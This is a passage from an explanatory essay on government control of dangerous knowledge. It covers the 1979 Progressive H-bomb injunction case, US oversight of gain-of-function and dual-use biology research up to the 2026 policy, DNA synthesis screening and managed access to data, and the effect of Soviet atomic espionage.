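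Goodale thought this argument went too far, since every invention combines facts that were already public. If the government could claim a new combination of facts because of its destructive potential, it would own any original idea about atomic energy as soon as somebody had it. He also pointed out that if Morland could write the article, many other people around the world could too.

Both arguments seem right but incomplete. Compiling information saves the next person work, which is why people buy textbooks. But suppressing a compilation achieves less when more people could produce it themselves, and a government with its own physicists was surely better placed to do so than Morland.

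Warren based his decision partly on compilation, but he also found that the article contained concepts that were vital to the weapon and that he could not find in public. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a court could suppress an article made up entirely of published facts.

### What the article might do

Warren asked whether the article was a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb and answered "Probably not". A country would still need a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists and engineers to build one. He worried that a medium-sized country that had these and wanted the weapon might use the article to skip the dead ends that had delayed others.

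Warren gave an example from the late 1930s, when French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions left an elementary point out of their equation, and nobody in the field noticed for about a year. A single sentence from someone who knew better would have saved them that time. He also observed that only five countries had hydrogen bombs some 26 years after the first American explosion, which suggested to him that the information was harder to obtain than the magazine claimed. The small number of countries is weak evidence for this, because a country may know how to build such a weapon but lack the money, the materials or the wish to do it.

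The magazine argued that other countries would eventually get the bomb anyway. Warren accepted that this might be true but thought a delay could matter a great deal. Germany had failed to get its V-1 and V-2 weapons working in time to materially affect the outcome of the Second World War, and he thought time was even more important with weapons capable of mass annihilation.

Morland wanted ordinary citizens to have informed opinions about nuclear weapons, and Knoll wanted to show that secrecy did not keep the country safe. Warren could find "no plausible reason" why people needed technical details to debate these questions. Morland replied, in effect, that his subject was the secrecy itself. Printing a secret is the most direct way to prove that it is poorly kept, so the deletions would have removed much of his evidence.

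### Why the Pentagon Papers did not save the magazine

Eight years earlier, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds. The Pentagon Papers were a history of events between three and twenty years old, whereas the hydrogen bomb was a current weapon. The government had given no convincing reason in 1971 why publication would do more than embarrass it. And in 1979 it could rely on a specific law, the Atomic Energy Act, which Warren called the "most vital difference".

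Warren held in a single sentence that "communicating" restricted data includes printing it in a magazine. Goodale had argued three days earlier that it does not. The Espionage Act uses very similar language, and the trial judge in the Pentagon Papers case had found that Congress deliberately left publication out of that act. Justice William Douglas had endorsed that reading in the Supreme Court.

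Warren added that he would have been justified in stopping the article even without the Act, because the government had met the test in Justice Stewart's concurrence. But Stewart's test required damage that would "surely" follow, and Warren's findings were less certain. He wrote that the article "could" help a medium-sized nation move faster and "could" materially reduce the time certain countries needed. Where he did find that damage "will" follow, he defined the damage as the speeding up itself. Faster weapons development abroad may be bad, but it is a less immediate harm than the danger to troop ships described in *Near v. Minnesota*.

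### The disparity of risk

Warren justified stopping the article with an argument he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped it, he would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but people could repair the damage later, since voters can repeal bad laws and courts can correct a judge's errors. If he wrongly allowed it, he "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could reverse.

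He gave no numbers, but the argument compares the expected harm from publishing the article with the harm from suppressing it. Suppression is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C, where p is the amount by which publication raises the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss in that catastrophe, and C is the harm from suppression.

Suppose that suppressing one article does $10 million worth of harm to the press and public debate, and that a thermonuclear war would kill 100 million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the loss from the war is $1,000 trillion. Suppression would then break even if it reduced the probability of war by one in 100 million. Someone who cares far more about free speech might value the harm from suppression at $10 billion, a thousand times higher, but the break-even reduction would still be only one in 100,000.

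No expert can tell whether a magazine article raises the chance of nuclear war by one in 100 million or not at all. Because the probability the government would need shrinks as the imagined catastrophe grows, a judge who accepted the comparison without asking for proof of the probability would have to suppress almost anything that somebody could connect with a nuclear war, including physics textbooks.

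Tiny, unproven probabilities can also support publishing the article. Knoll believed that open debate made the country safer than secrecy did. If secrecy raised the chance of nuclear war by one in 100 million, perhaps by protecting a foolish policy from criticism, suppressing the article would cause as much expected harm as Warren was trying to avoid.

The calculation should also count only the risk that the court order removes. Suppose publication would raise the probability of war by one in 10,000, but the same information has a 90% chance of coming out anyway, soon enough to make no difference. The order then reduces the probability of war by only one in 100,000, which is exactly the break-even point at the higher estimate of the harm from censorship.

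Requiring strong proof avoids these problems. In 1971 the *New York Times* told the Supreme Court that for a court to block publication, the link between publication and disaster must be direct and the probabilities must be "very high, near to certainty", a phrase Goodale quoted. Under that rule, the government cannot make up for a negligible probability by describing a larger disaster. But taken literally, the rule would force a judge to allow an article with a one in ten chance of killing 100 million people, or ten million expected deaths, which hardly anyone would want.

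A better rule might accept a lower probability of harm when the potential loss is greater, but require the government to prove that probability with evidence the other side can challenge. Warren had evidence that the article might help other countries get hydrogen bombs sooner, and the Secretaries of State and Defense both said it would increase the risk of proliferation. Warren had much less evidence about how likely this was to lead to a war that would not otherwise happen. Yet the disparity was so great only because of the possibility of annihilation, so he was combining the probability of proliferation with the loss from annihilation.

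Procedural safeguards can also help. Harris (2007), in *The First Amendment and the End of the World*, would let the government restrict only the most catastrophically dangerous information. Officials would need a warrant before seizing it, and a court would have to review the seizure soon afterwards.

### The offer of mediation

Warren did not want to issue the injunction. On 26 March he gave the parties until 2 p.m. to consider mediation by a panel of two weapons scientists, two media representatives and a lawyer or retired judge. The panel would have had ten days to work on the disputed deletions. When the parties did not both agree to mediation, he issued a preliminary injunction. He said he had hoped to avoid a situation that might set "a dangerous precedent", according to The Press' *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* (1979).

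The Federation of American Scientists had proposed settling out of court. It thought publication could damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, but it also feared that a court fight could damage the First Amendment. It expected the conflict to recur in other fields. Research using recombinant DNA, then a new technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, might someday reveal "means of destruction that ought not be published" and also raise policy questions that the public badly needed to discuss. The group wanted a settlement that scientists and publishers could copy in such cases.

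### The reports on the open shelves

In a June recording, Knoll said that besides blocking the article, the injunction kept him from confirming or denying anything other people published on the subject, which made it hard to explain in public what the case was about (Minnesota Public Radio, 1979). *The Milwaukee Sentinel* had already sent a reporter, Joe Manning, to research the subject in public libraries, and printed what he found on 30 April and 1 May.

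Dmitri Rotow, a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union, did more damage to the government's case when he found two Livermore reports on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the government's other main weapons laboratory. Both contained detailed information on hydrogen bombs. Officials had declassified them by mistake, and according to the defence they had been on the shelves for several years. The government removed them once it discovered the error. It also agreed in writing that one of the reports revealed all three concepts it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

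The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the secret was already out. He heard the arguments in a closed hearing on 12 June and refused three days later. In his second *United States v. Progressive, Inc* opinion (1979), he held that mistakenly declassifying the reports did not put them in the public domain or prevent the government from protecting the information later. He dismissed the newspaper and magazine articles as speculation. Some contained one or another of the three concepts, but he found that only Morland's article described them all accurately and in detail.

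Two parts of this answer are hard to defend. The first is Warren's reliance on an earlier ruling that classified information becomes public only when officials disclose it, because readers are suspicious of rumours from other sources. That reasoning applies to the *Sentinel* articles, but much less well to genuine laboratory reports that officials had released, even by accident.

The other weak point is the burden of proof, which was on the government. Warren kept the injunction in place even though he wrote that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or intelligence agents had obtained the reports. If they had, the injunction was protecting a secret that some foreign governments already knew.

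The judge later gave a narrower reason for the injunction. He said that information on possibly two of the three concepts had been available in March, and that he had issued the injunction to protect the third. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, the magazine's own account of the case, cites more than 25 publications and broadcasts in the court record that had stated one or more of the concepts by November.

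### The Hansen letter and the government's withdrawal

The magazine's appeal moved slowly, partly because of its own lawyers. They took 81 days to write their opening brief and didn't ask the appeals court for a quick hearing until 15 June, four days before its summer recess. The court set the hearing for 10 September. In *Morland v. Sprecher*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1979) declined to order an earlier date because the defendants had given up any right to a faster hearing by waiting so long. Justices White and Brennan dissented. Morland and the editors learned only from the courts that their lawyers had lost them this right.

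Meanwhile, the lawsuit was drawing attention to the information it was supposed to protect. In April, a group of scientists at Argonne complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government's court statements had in effect confirmed Morland's account. They said nobody could have confirmed it from unclassified sources. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but *The Daily Californian*, a student newspaper in Berkeley, printed it in June.

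A copy reached Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. He had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb, and the first person whose design the department classified would win. On 27 August Hansen, who had not seen Morland's article, wrote to Senator Charles Percy explaining what he had worked out from public sources. He sent copies of the letter to several newspapers.

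The government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian* on Saturday 15 September, but *The Madison Press Connection* printed the letter the next day. On Monday the Justice Department dropped both cases. According to The Daily Collegian's *Government drops nuclear secrets suit* (1979), department spokesman Terrence Adamson said that the letter exposed the three concepts the government had been trying to protect and that its publication had injured the United States. A lawyer for the magazine concluded that "prior restraint doesn't work".

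An injunction works badly when many people hold the information. Each order bound only the publishers it named, so officials had to find any others before they went to press. Still, the injunction kept Morland's article out of print for half a year. In The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*, Knoll put the magazine's legal costs at $150,000 and called the financial effect "catastrophic". The Progressive ran the article as its cover story in November 1979.

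### The ruling's legal weight

Warren issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a judge can grant before trial if the party requesting it seems likely to win. The trial never took place. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit disposed of the case in one word, "DISMISSED" (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). It wrote no opinion on whether Warren had been right, and the Supreme Court had considered only the case's timetable.

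Some later accounts make the outcome seem more settled than it was. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* reports that the appeals court vacated the injunction, and describes Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent for decisions about classification. But a federal trial judge's opinion does not bind other judges, even in the same district. They may find Warren's reasoning persuasive, but they can reject his reading of the Atomic Energy Act, his view of compiled facts and his argument about the disparity of risk. On 30 September 1980 the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone over the affair, so no criminal court ruled on these questions either.

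## How do governments oversee dangerous biological research and its publication?

The United States has no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for biology. The policy that most shapes how officials treat biologists' results is a short directive from September 1985, which the Reagan administration wrote out of concern about Soviet spying. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. The results were to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control, the funding agency had to classify the research, and it had to consider this before awarding the grant. Otherwise officials could not restrict how scientists carried out or reported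 the research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

The administration relied on a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. It found that the Soviet Union had obtained a good deal of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication. That finding was a good reason not to censor engineering journals, but it is less relevant to biology, where the worry is often a small group or an accident rather than a rival army.

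University scientists welcomed the directive, but *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that a careful reading revealed a loophole. The exception for statutes is wide because it covers the export control laws.

An agency can classify a study of a dangerous virus, but then only people with security clearances can read it, which excludes nearly all the foreign doctors and health officials who might face an outbreak. If the agency leaves the study unclassified, anyone can read it. Most later American policy on dangerous biology seeks a middle course, usually by attaching conditions to grants or asking scientists to withhold details voluntarily.

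### The bird flu papers

The problem became urgent in 2011, after two research teams each made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever cause a human pandemic, and which changes public health laboratories should look for in wild viruses. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

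The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, to read both papers. In December 2011 officials announced that the board had advised the journals to print the general findings but leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Neither the board nor the officials could order this, because the research was not classified. The editors were willing to consider cuts if the government found a way to get the missing details to scientists who needed them.

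Nobody found a way in time to share the detailed methods only with selected people. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, in many countries, and then stop the recipients from passing the details on. American export rules made this harder because they exempt openly published research but might not exempt a methods section sent only to selected foreigners.

At the end of March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed itself. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. Fouchier's revised paper made it clearer that the ferrets infected through the air had not died, and the members had heard more about how the results could help people monitor wild viruses. They also knew that no system was ready for sharing the details selectively. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained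 afterwards that the agenda and the choice of speakers had favoured publication.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The request for redaction therefore delayed the details by about five or six months, roughly as long as the injunction kept Morland's article out of *The Progressive*. The government didn't go to court this time, but the delay depended on two editors and two scientists being willing to wait.

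Flu researchers also voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012. They planned to stop for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the American government issued two new policy documents the month after they resumed. Some critics had always thought the experiments were more dangerous than the papers. Redacting a paper may hinder a terrorist, but it doesn't prevent a laboratory worker from catching the virus and spreading it outside the laboratory.

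### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government also required Fouchier to get an export licence. European Union rules require a licence to send certain "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses, outside the Union, including listed viruses and the know-how for producing them. Dutch officials decided that emailing the manuscript to *Science* in the United States would be an export. Fouchier at first said he would publish without a licence, but he applied under protest in April 2012, and the government granted the licence within days.

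Erasmus Medical Center continued to dispute the principle, arguing that the paper was covered by the European rules' exemptions for basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It held that the research had a practical aim, since the team had set out to make a virus spread through the air, and that the paper went beyond what other scientists had already published. The judges read the exemptions narrowly because the rules exist to stop the spread of biological weapons.

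In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam set that ruling aside on procedural grounds. Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it, so the court saw no dispute left to decide. It did not rule on whether a scientist needs permission to send a virology paper to a foreign journal.

The Haarlem court's reasoning would cover a lot of science, because most biologists can name a practical aim for their work, and any paper worth publishing adds something to the public domain. Grant committees also encourage biologists to name such aims. But the actual burden on Fouchier was a wait of a few days, much less than Bernstein faced over four pages of code.

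### Reviewing dual-use research of concern

On 29 March 2012, as the advisory board met to reconsider the two papers, the US government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research whose results could be directly misapplied to cause serious harm. Nearly all biological research could be misused somehow, so the policy narrowed its scope in stages.

A reviewer first asked whether a project used any of 15 listed agents and toxins, including Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and highly pathogenic bird flu. If so, the reviewer asked whether the work could reasonably be expected to have one of seven effects:

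- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity or making a vaccine less effective
- helping the agent resist treatment or avoid detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making a host population more susceptible
- recreating an extinct agent

A project that met both tests still counted as DURC only if someone judged that its results could be directly misapplied. A laboratory might study Ebola for years without doing any DURC.

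Under the 2012 policy, the funding agencies reviewed the projects they already paid for. A second policy, issued in 2014 and in force from September 2015, gave most of this work to universities and other research institutions. The scientist leading a project had to report it if it used a listed agent. A committee at the institution (the institutional review entity) then decided whether the project was DURC. If it was, the institution told the funding agency and wrote a plan for reducing the risk. The agency had to approve the plan, and the committee had to keep it under review.

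The plan might require the scientist to change an experiment, use stronger containment, check that existing drugs still worked against the modified agent, or agree with the agency on when and how to publish. If these measures could not reduce the risk enough, the agency could request redactions to the publication, classify the research, or stop funding it. The 1985 directive required redaction to be voluntary unless the research was classified.

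The penalty for breaking the DURC policy was the loss of federal money. This is severe for a university virologist, since NIH grants may pay for the whole laboratory. But ignoring the policy was not a crime, unlike disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States.

The list of 15 agents was easy to apply, but it included no coronaviruses. A scientist could make an unlisted virus more transmissible, creating the danger the policy was meant to address, without having to report the work.

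### From the funding pause to the 2025 order

In the summer of 2014, workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and the agency disclosed that it had accidentally shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Government scientists also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. These accidents weakened the argument that careful laboratories could be trusted with anything, though none involved a leak of secret information.

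That October the White House stopped new funding for certain "gain-of-function" experiments. The term broadly means giving an organism a new or stronger ability, but in this debate it usually means making a pathogen more dangerous. The pause covered work that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the air. Officials asked scientists already funded for such work to stop voluntarily.

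The pause lasted until December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a special review for projects likely to create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers would consider whether the work was scientifically sound, its benefits justified its risks, and a safer method could answer the same question. Only a few projects went through this review, and the department did not publish the reviewers' names or reasoning, so outsiders could not tell whether the department judged projects well or reviewed too few of them.

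COVID-19 made the issue much more political. Some people suspected that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan, where American money had supported experiments on bat coronaviruses. In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined the older rules and greatly lengthened the list of agents covered. The policy divided risky research into two categories, dual use research of concern (DURC) and work on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), the rules would send more studies to special review but were narrower than a 2023 proposal.

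The policy was unusually well received on both sides of the debate. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for stricter controls, gave it an A minus because it was clearer and more specific than the old guidance. He was disappointed that the government still would not publish detailed information about the research it evaluated. Scientists who had worried that controls would obstruct useful virus research were also largely optimistic.

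It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, directing the White House science office to replace the policy. The order also halted federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. In a notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH said it would end support for such projects by foreign entities in "countries of concern" or in countries without adequate oversight, and suspend the others.

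NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) followed in June. Agencies eventually paused 40 projects, about half of them related to tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网). Scientists objected that tuberculosis was an odd focus for a pandemic policy because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

### The rules now in force

The replacement policy came on 20 July 2026, more than a year after the order. It replaces the 2024 policy, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency. The policy itself, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also replaces the oversight described in the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents.

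The new policy drops the list of agents and covers any biological agent capable of causing harm, including toxins and engineered organisms. It keeps the seven effects from 2012 almost word for word. Under the old rules, an experiment likely to make a listed virus more transmissible went to a committee, which might approve it with precautions. Now the government will not fund research that is intended to produce any of the seven effects, does produce one or has a "substantial risk" of doing so, if the work could also have significant negative consequences for society. A footnote extends the ban to mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use.

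Research that only "could potentially" have one of these effects and such consequences counts as potential dangerous gain-of-function research, and an agency may still fund it after review. The lead scientist must first state in writing whether the proposal falls into either class. If it might, the scientist and a committee of at least five experts at the institution write an initial analysis of its risks and benefits. If an agency is interested in funding the work, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan for changing the experiments so that nothing prohibited happens. A single independent, government-wide board then advises the agency, normally within 90 days.

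The board may also audit up to a quarter of the proposals that applicants said raised no such concern. A scientist whose project unexpectedly raises one must stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the government, so a false statement on a form could lead to large financial penalties.

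The rules on publication are much less strict. A risk plan may require scientists to warn a journal before they submit a manuscript, and authors must describe their precautions if the journal asks. Journals "should consider" setting up their own reviews. The government mostly tries to keep scientists from producing dangerous results, which avoids another argument over whether to publish them but works only when somebody can foresee the results.

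Much of this is not yet in effect. The policy gives agencies 180 days to issue their guidance in one place and 120 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on 17 November. Harvard Medical School still advised its researchers to watch for the guidance in a list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November. The projects NIH flagged in 2025 stay paused until it issues its requirements. The strictest rule affecting many of these scientists in late 2026 has therefore been a suspension that began 18 months earlier as a temporary measure.

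Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, defended the change in a statement carried by VOA, saying it replaced "weak oversight with clear, enforceable safeguards". The new penalties and audits do make the policy more enforceable, but it's harder to agree that it is clear. A company that wants to know how quickly a bacterium might become resistant to a new antibiotic would naturally expose the bacterium to the drug and see what survives, but "conferring resistance" is one of the seven effects. Whether the government may pay for the experiment depends on how likely resistance is and how bad the consequences might be, and two sensible reviewers could disagree about both.

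The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) said the broadly defined categories would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Its strategy chief, Allen Segal, said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research to detect and treat illness, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had been fairly positive about the 2024 rules, thought officials intended "to put a chill on all kinds of research" connected with infectious diseases, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Lipsitch objected that the result could turn out too permissive or too restrictive. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported that he had cautiously supported the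 2025 order, so he was not objecting to regulating virologists in general.

The critics are probably right about the drafting, but the precise list omitted coronaviruses, the family that includes the virus that caused Covid-19. Replacing the list with judgment allows oversight to cover unfamiliar dangers. It also leaves scientists unsure whether their next grant application is lawful, and a cautious university will tell them not to apply.

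### What federal money cannot reach

Each of these policies, from 2012 to 2026, works mainly through federal funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the 2025 order called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered. The 2026 policy does not include one. According to its first footnote, stopping all such work by American entities would require further action by Congress, and private research is left to a working group.

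The policy reaches some private work indirectly. An institution that takes any federal life-science money must check all its projects, including those funded by a foundation or company, and report the risky ones to its main funding agency each year. A laboratory that takes no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to do something similar. If it does not, it may have trouble getting federal grants or contracts later, but this does not deter laboratories that don't want them.

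Other rules apply to everyone. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, anyone who wants to possess certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and follow safety rules, and violations can be crimes. The programme controls these materials and who has access to them, but generally not what those people write. The government has therefore been far more willing to regulate possession of anthrax than knowledge about it, whereas the Atomic Energy Act covers both plutonium and information about it.

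The same limit affects newer controls on synthetic DNA. Customers can email a DNA sequence to a company and receive the molecule by post. Many suppliers first check the sequence against known pathogens and toxins. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers and check every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that a federal standards agency has tested. Machines that print DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs the software has not authorised. NIH grantees have until July 2027 to comply with the rules for DNA purchases and until October 2027 for the machines.

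In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Hayley Severance and Jake Jordan call the federal screening policy workable but too narrow. Private laboratories and individuals can still buy from a supplier that does no checking, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for checks that its competitors skip. A later administration could also revise the policy without Congress. Severance and Jordan want Congress to pass a law covering every supplier, and say that major American DNA companies have endorsed the idea. The companies' support makes sense, since those that screen are losing business to competitors that don't.

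A screening law would avoid many of the difficulties of controlling publication, because it would matter less who had read a paper if they could not obtain the material it described. But the screening software has to recognise dangerous sequences, and AI has made that harder.

### Giving sensitive data only to vetted users

In October 2025, a team including Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft published a study in *Science* on whether AI protein-design tools could defeat DNA screening. Screening software mostly looks for sequences that resemble known threats. A design tool can propose a version of a dangerous protein whose sequence looks quite different but which may fold into much the same shape and perhaps do the same thing. The team took 72 proteins of concern, generated more than 70,000 altered versions on a computer, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening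 systems. Some systems missed many of them. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could only estimate which would have worked.

The team noticed the problem in 2023 and handled it the way security researchers handle a bug in a web browser. They privately told the software makers, DNA companies and government officials, and helped the makers improve their systems before saying anything in public. After the changes, the systems caught an average of about 97% of the versions that the team judged most likely to work.

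The paper then raised the same question as the bird flu papers had. Other scientists needed the data to check the results and build better software, but the data included a ready-made collection of sequences that might get past a careless supplier. *Science* agreed to managed access, which gives sensitive material only to vetted users instead of publishing it or withholding it entirely. The article is public, but a nonprofit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the sensitive data and some of the code, sorted into tiers by risk. Applicants say who they are and why they want the material, and those the nonprofit approves sign an agreement on how they will use it. The researchers also arranged long-term funding for the scheme and a way to release material that stops being dangerous.

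This is close to what the advisory board wanted in 2011. It was easier this time partly because an organisation was ready to do the vetting, and partly because readers could understand the finding without the withheld files, so the scientific argument could be published intact. The scientists whose work the scheme restricts also support it. Inman thought such support essential when he was trying to restrain cryptographers.

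Withholding the compiled variants offers limited protection because many protein design tools are public, so a skilled person could generate new variants without requesting the existing ones. As with Morland's article, withholding the compilation mainly delays such a person. It would do little good if screening systems were not also improving. Severance and Jordan want Congress to have the government test these systems against AI-designed sequences.

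Some researchers want to extend managed access to the data used to train biological AI models. In early 2026, an international group writing in *Science* proposed five "biosecurity data levels", modelled on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use for handling microbes. Most biological data would remain open. The strictest controls would apply to a small amount of data linking a pathogen's genetic sequence to properties such as how well it spreads or evades immunity. Approved researchers could still use this data, probably within secure computing systems, but could not freely download it to train any model they liked.

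Limiting the biological data used to train AI models rests on the assumption that a model predicts poorly when it has seen few similar examples. Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world, provides some evidence for this. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the model performed poorly on them. But the weights were public, and other researchers later recovered some of the missing ability by training the model further on viral sequences. Leaving data out is therefore a weak protection when both the weights and the missing data are available. Controls on new measurements could do more, because people without access to the data could not train a model on it.

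Biologists already accept managed access to protect patients' privacy. Researchers who want sensitive human genetic data often have to apply to a repository and meet security standards, and in December 2025 NIH proposed tighter rules for such data. Privacy is a more familiar reason to restrict data than preventing biological weapons, but the procedures and drawbacks are similar. Applications take time, small institutions may struggle to meet the security standards, and scientists in poorer countries, who may be the first to see a new outbreak, may find it harder to persuade a committee in a rich one.

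The 2026 research policy covers proposals to make a dangerous agent in the laboratory, even if a computer designed it, but it does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A scientist may therefore use federal money to build a model that designs new biological agents. The White House science office is to assemble a group to monitor the subject. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats biological data and biological AI tools as separate problems of prevention, alongside DNA screening. This division is sensible because a committee can refuse to share a new dataset but cannot recall a tool that thousands of people have already downloaded.

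## Did nuclear and biological secrecy slow the spread of weapons?

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the world might have 15 or 20 nuclear powers in the 1970s, as Burr recalls in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (2003). There are nine today. Secrecy may partly explain why there aren't more, but there are several other explanations. Plutonium and bomb-grade uranium are hard to get, and weapons programmes are expensive. Nearly every country has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and most governments don't want the bomb enough to accept the consequences of pursuing it.

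The physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated in a 1946 article, discussed in Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, that a country such as Russia, France, China, Argentina, Sweden or Switzerland could make atomic weapons in about five years. Of these, only Russia, France and China ever did. Sweden and Switzerland both studied the bomb seriously but gave it up for reasons other than ignorance of physics.

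The number of nuclear powers is therefore weak evidence of how well secrecy worked. Cases where the information got out but the other obstacles remained are more useful, because they can show whether weapons followed sooner.

### What the Soviet Union gained from spying

The Manhattan Project was one of the most tightly guarded programmes the United States had run, yet it generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (2014). The most damaging spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British mission. The British had vouched for him and the Americans made no further inquiry, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951). By one Soviet estimate, all the spies together supplied 10,000 typewritten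 pages.

Some of the most useful information was very short. In 1940 Soviet physicists concluded that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they had no practical way of making. In 1943 they learned from spies that the British and Americans expected natural uranium to work, and they almost immediately found the mistake in their own approach, as Ord recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022). They also learned that reactors would produce plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb. The Berkeley paper on neptunium, published about three years earlier, had hinted at the same thing, but the Soviets had not noticed its importance.

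Igor Kurchatov, who ran the Soviet bomb project, couldn't tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and the physicists then did the research themselves, according to a 1995 Carnegie Corporation account of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*. Repeating this work must have used up some of the time that spying saved.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most probable date. The Joint Committee concluded in 1951 that spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months, while Burr (2009) and Ord both put the gain at one or two years. A Los Alamos veteran, writing for the Hoover Institution, guessed that spying had sped up the programme "maybe by three years, maybe by twenty years". Twenty years seems much too high, since Soviet scientists were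 already working out the physics midway through the war. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* concludes that they could have built a bomb within a few years without spying.

The Soviets had more trouble getting uranium than getting information. Gordin writes that an American-led trust controlled 97% of the world's known uranium supply, and that the shortage of uranium and weak Soviet industry were among the main things that slowed the project. Kurchatov thought that uranium captured in Germany brought forward his first plutonium reactor by about a year. The captured uranium may therefore have saved the Soviets nearly as much time as their spies did.

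If spying saved the Soviets one or two years, perfect secrecy would have delayed their bomb by about that long. Even a delay that short could have been valuable. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support Kim Il-sung's plan to invade South Korea, which North Korea carried out in June 1950. A twelve-month delay would have put the first Soviet test two months after the invasion, though Stalin might have approved the plan anyway.

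### Why ideas leaked even from Los Alamos

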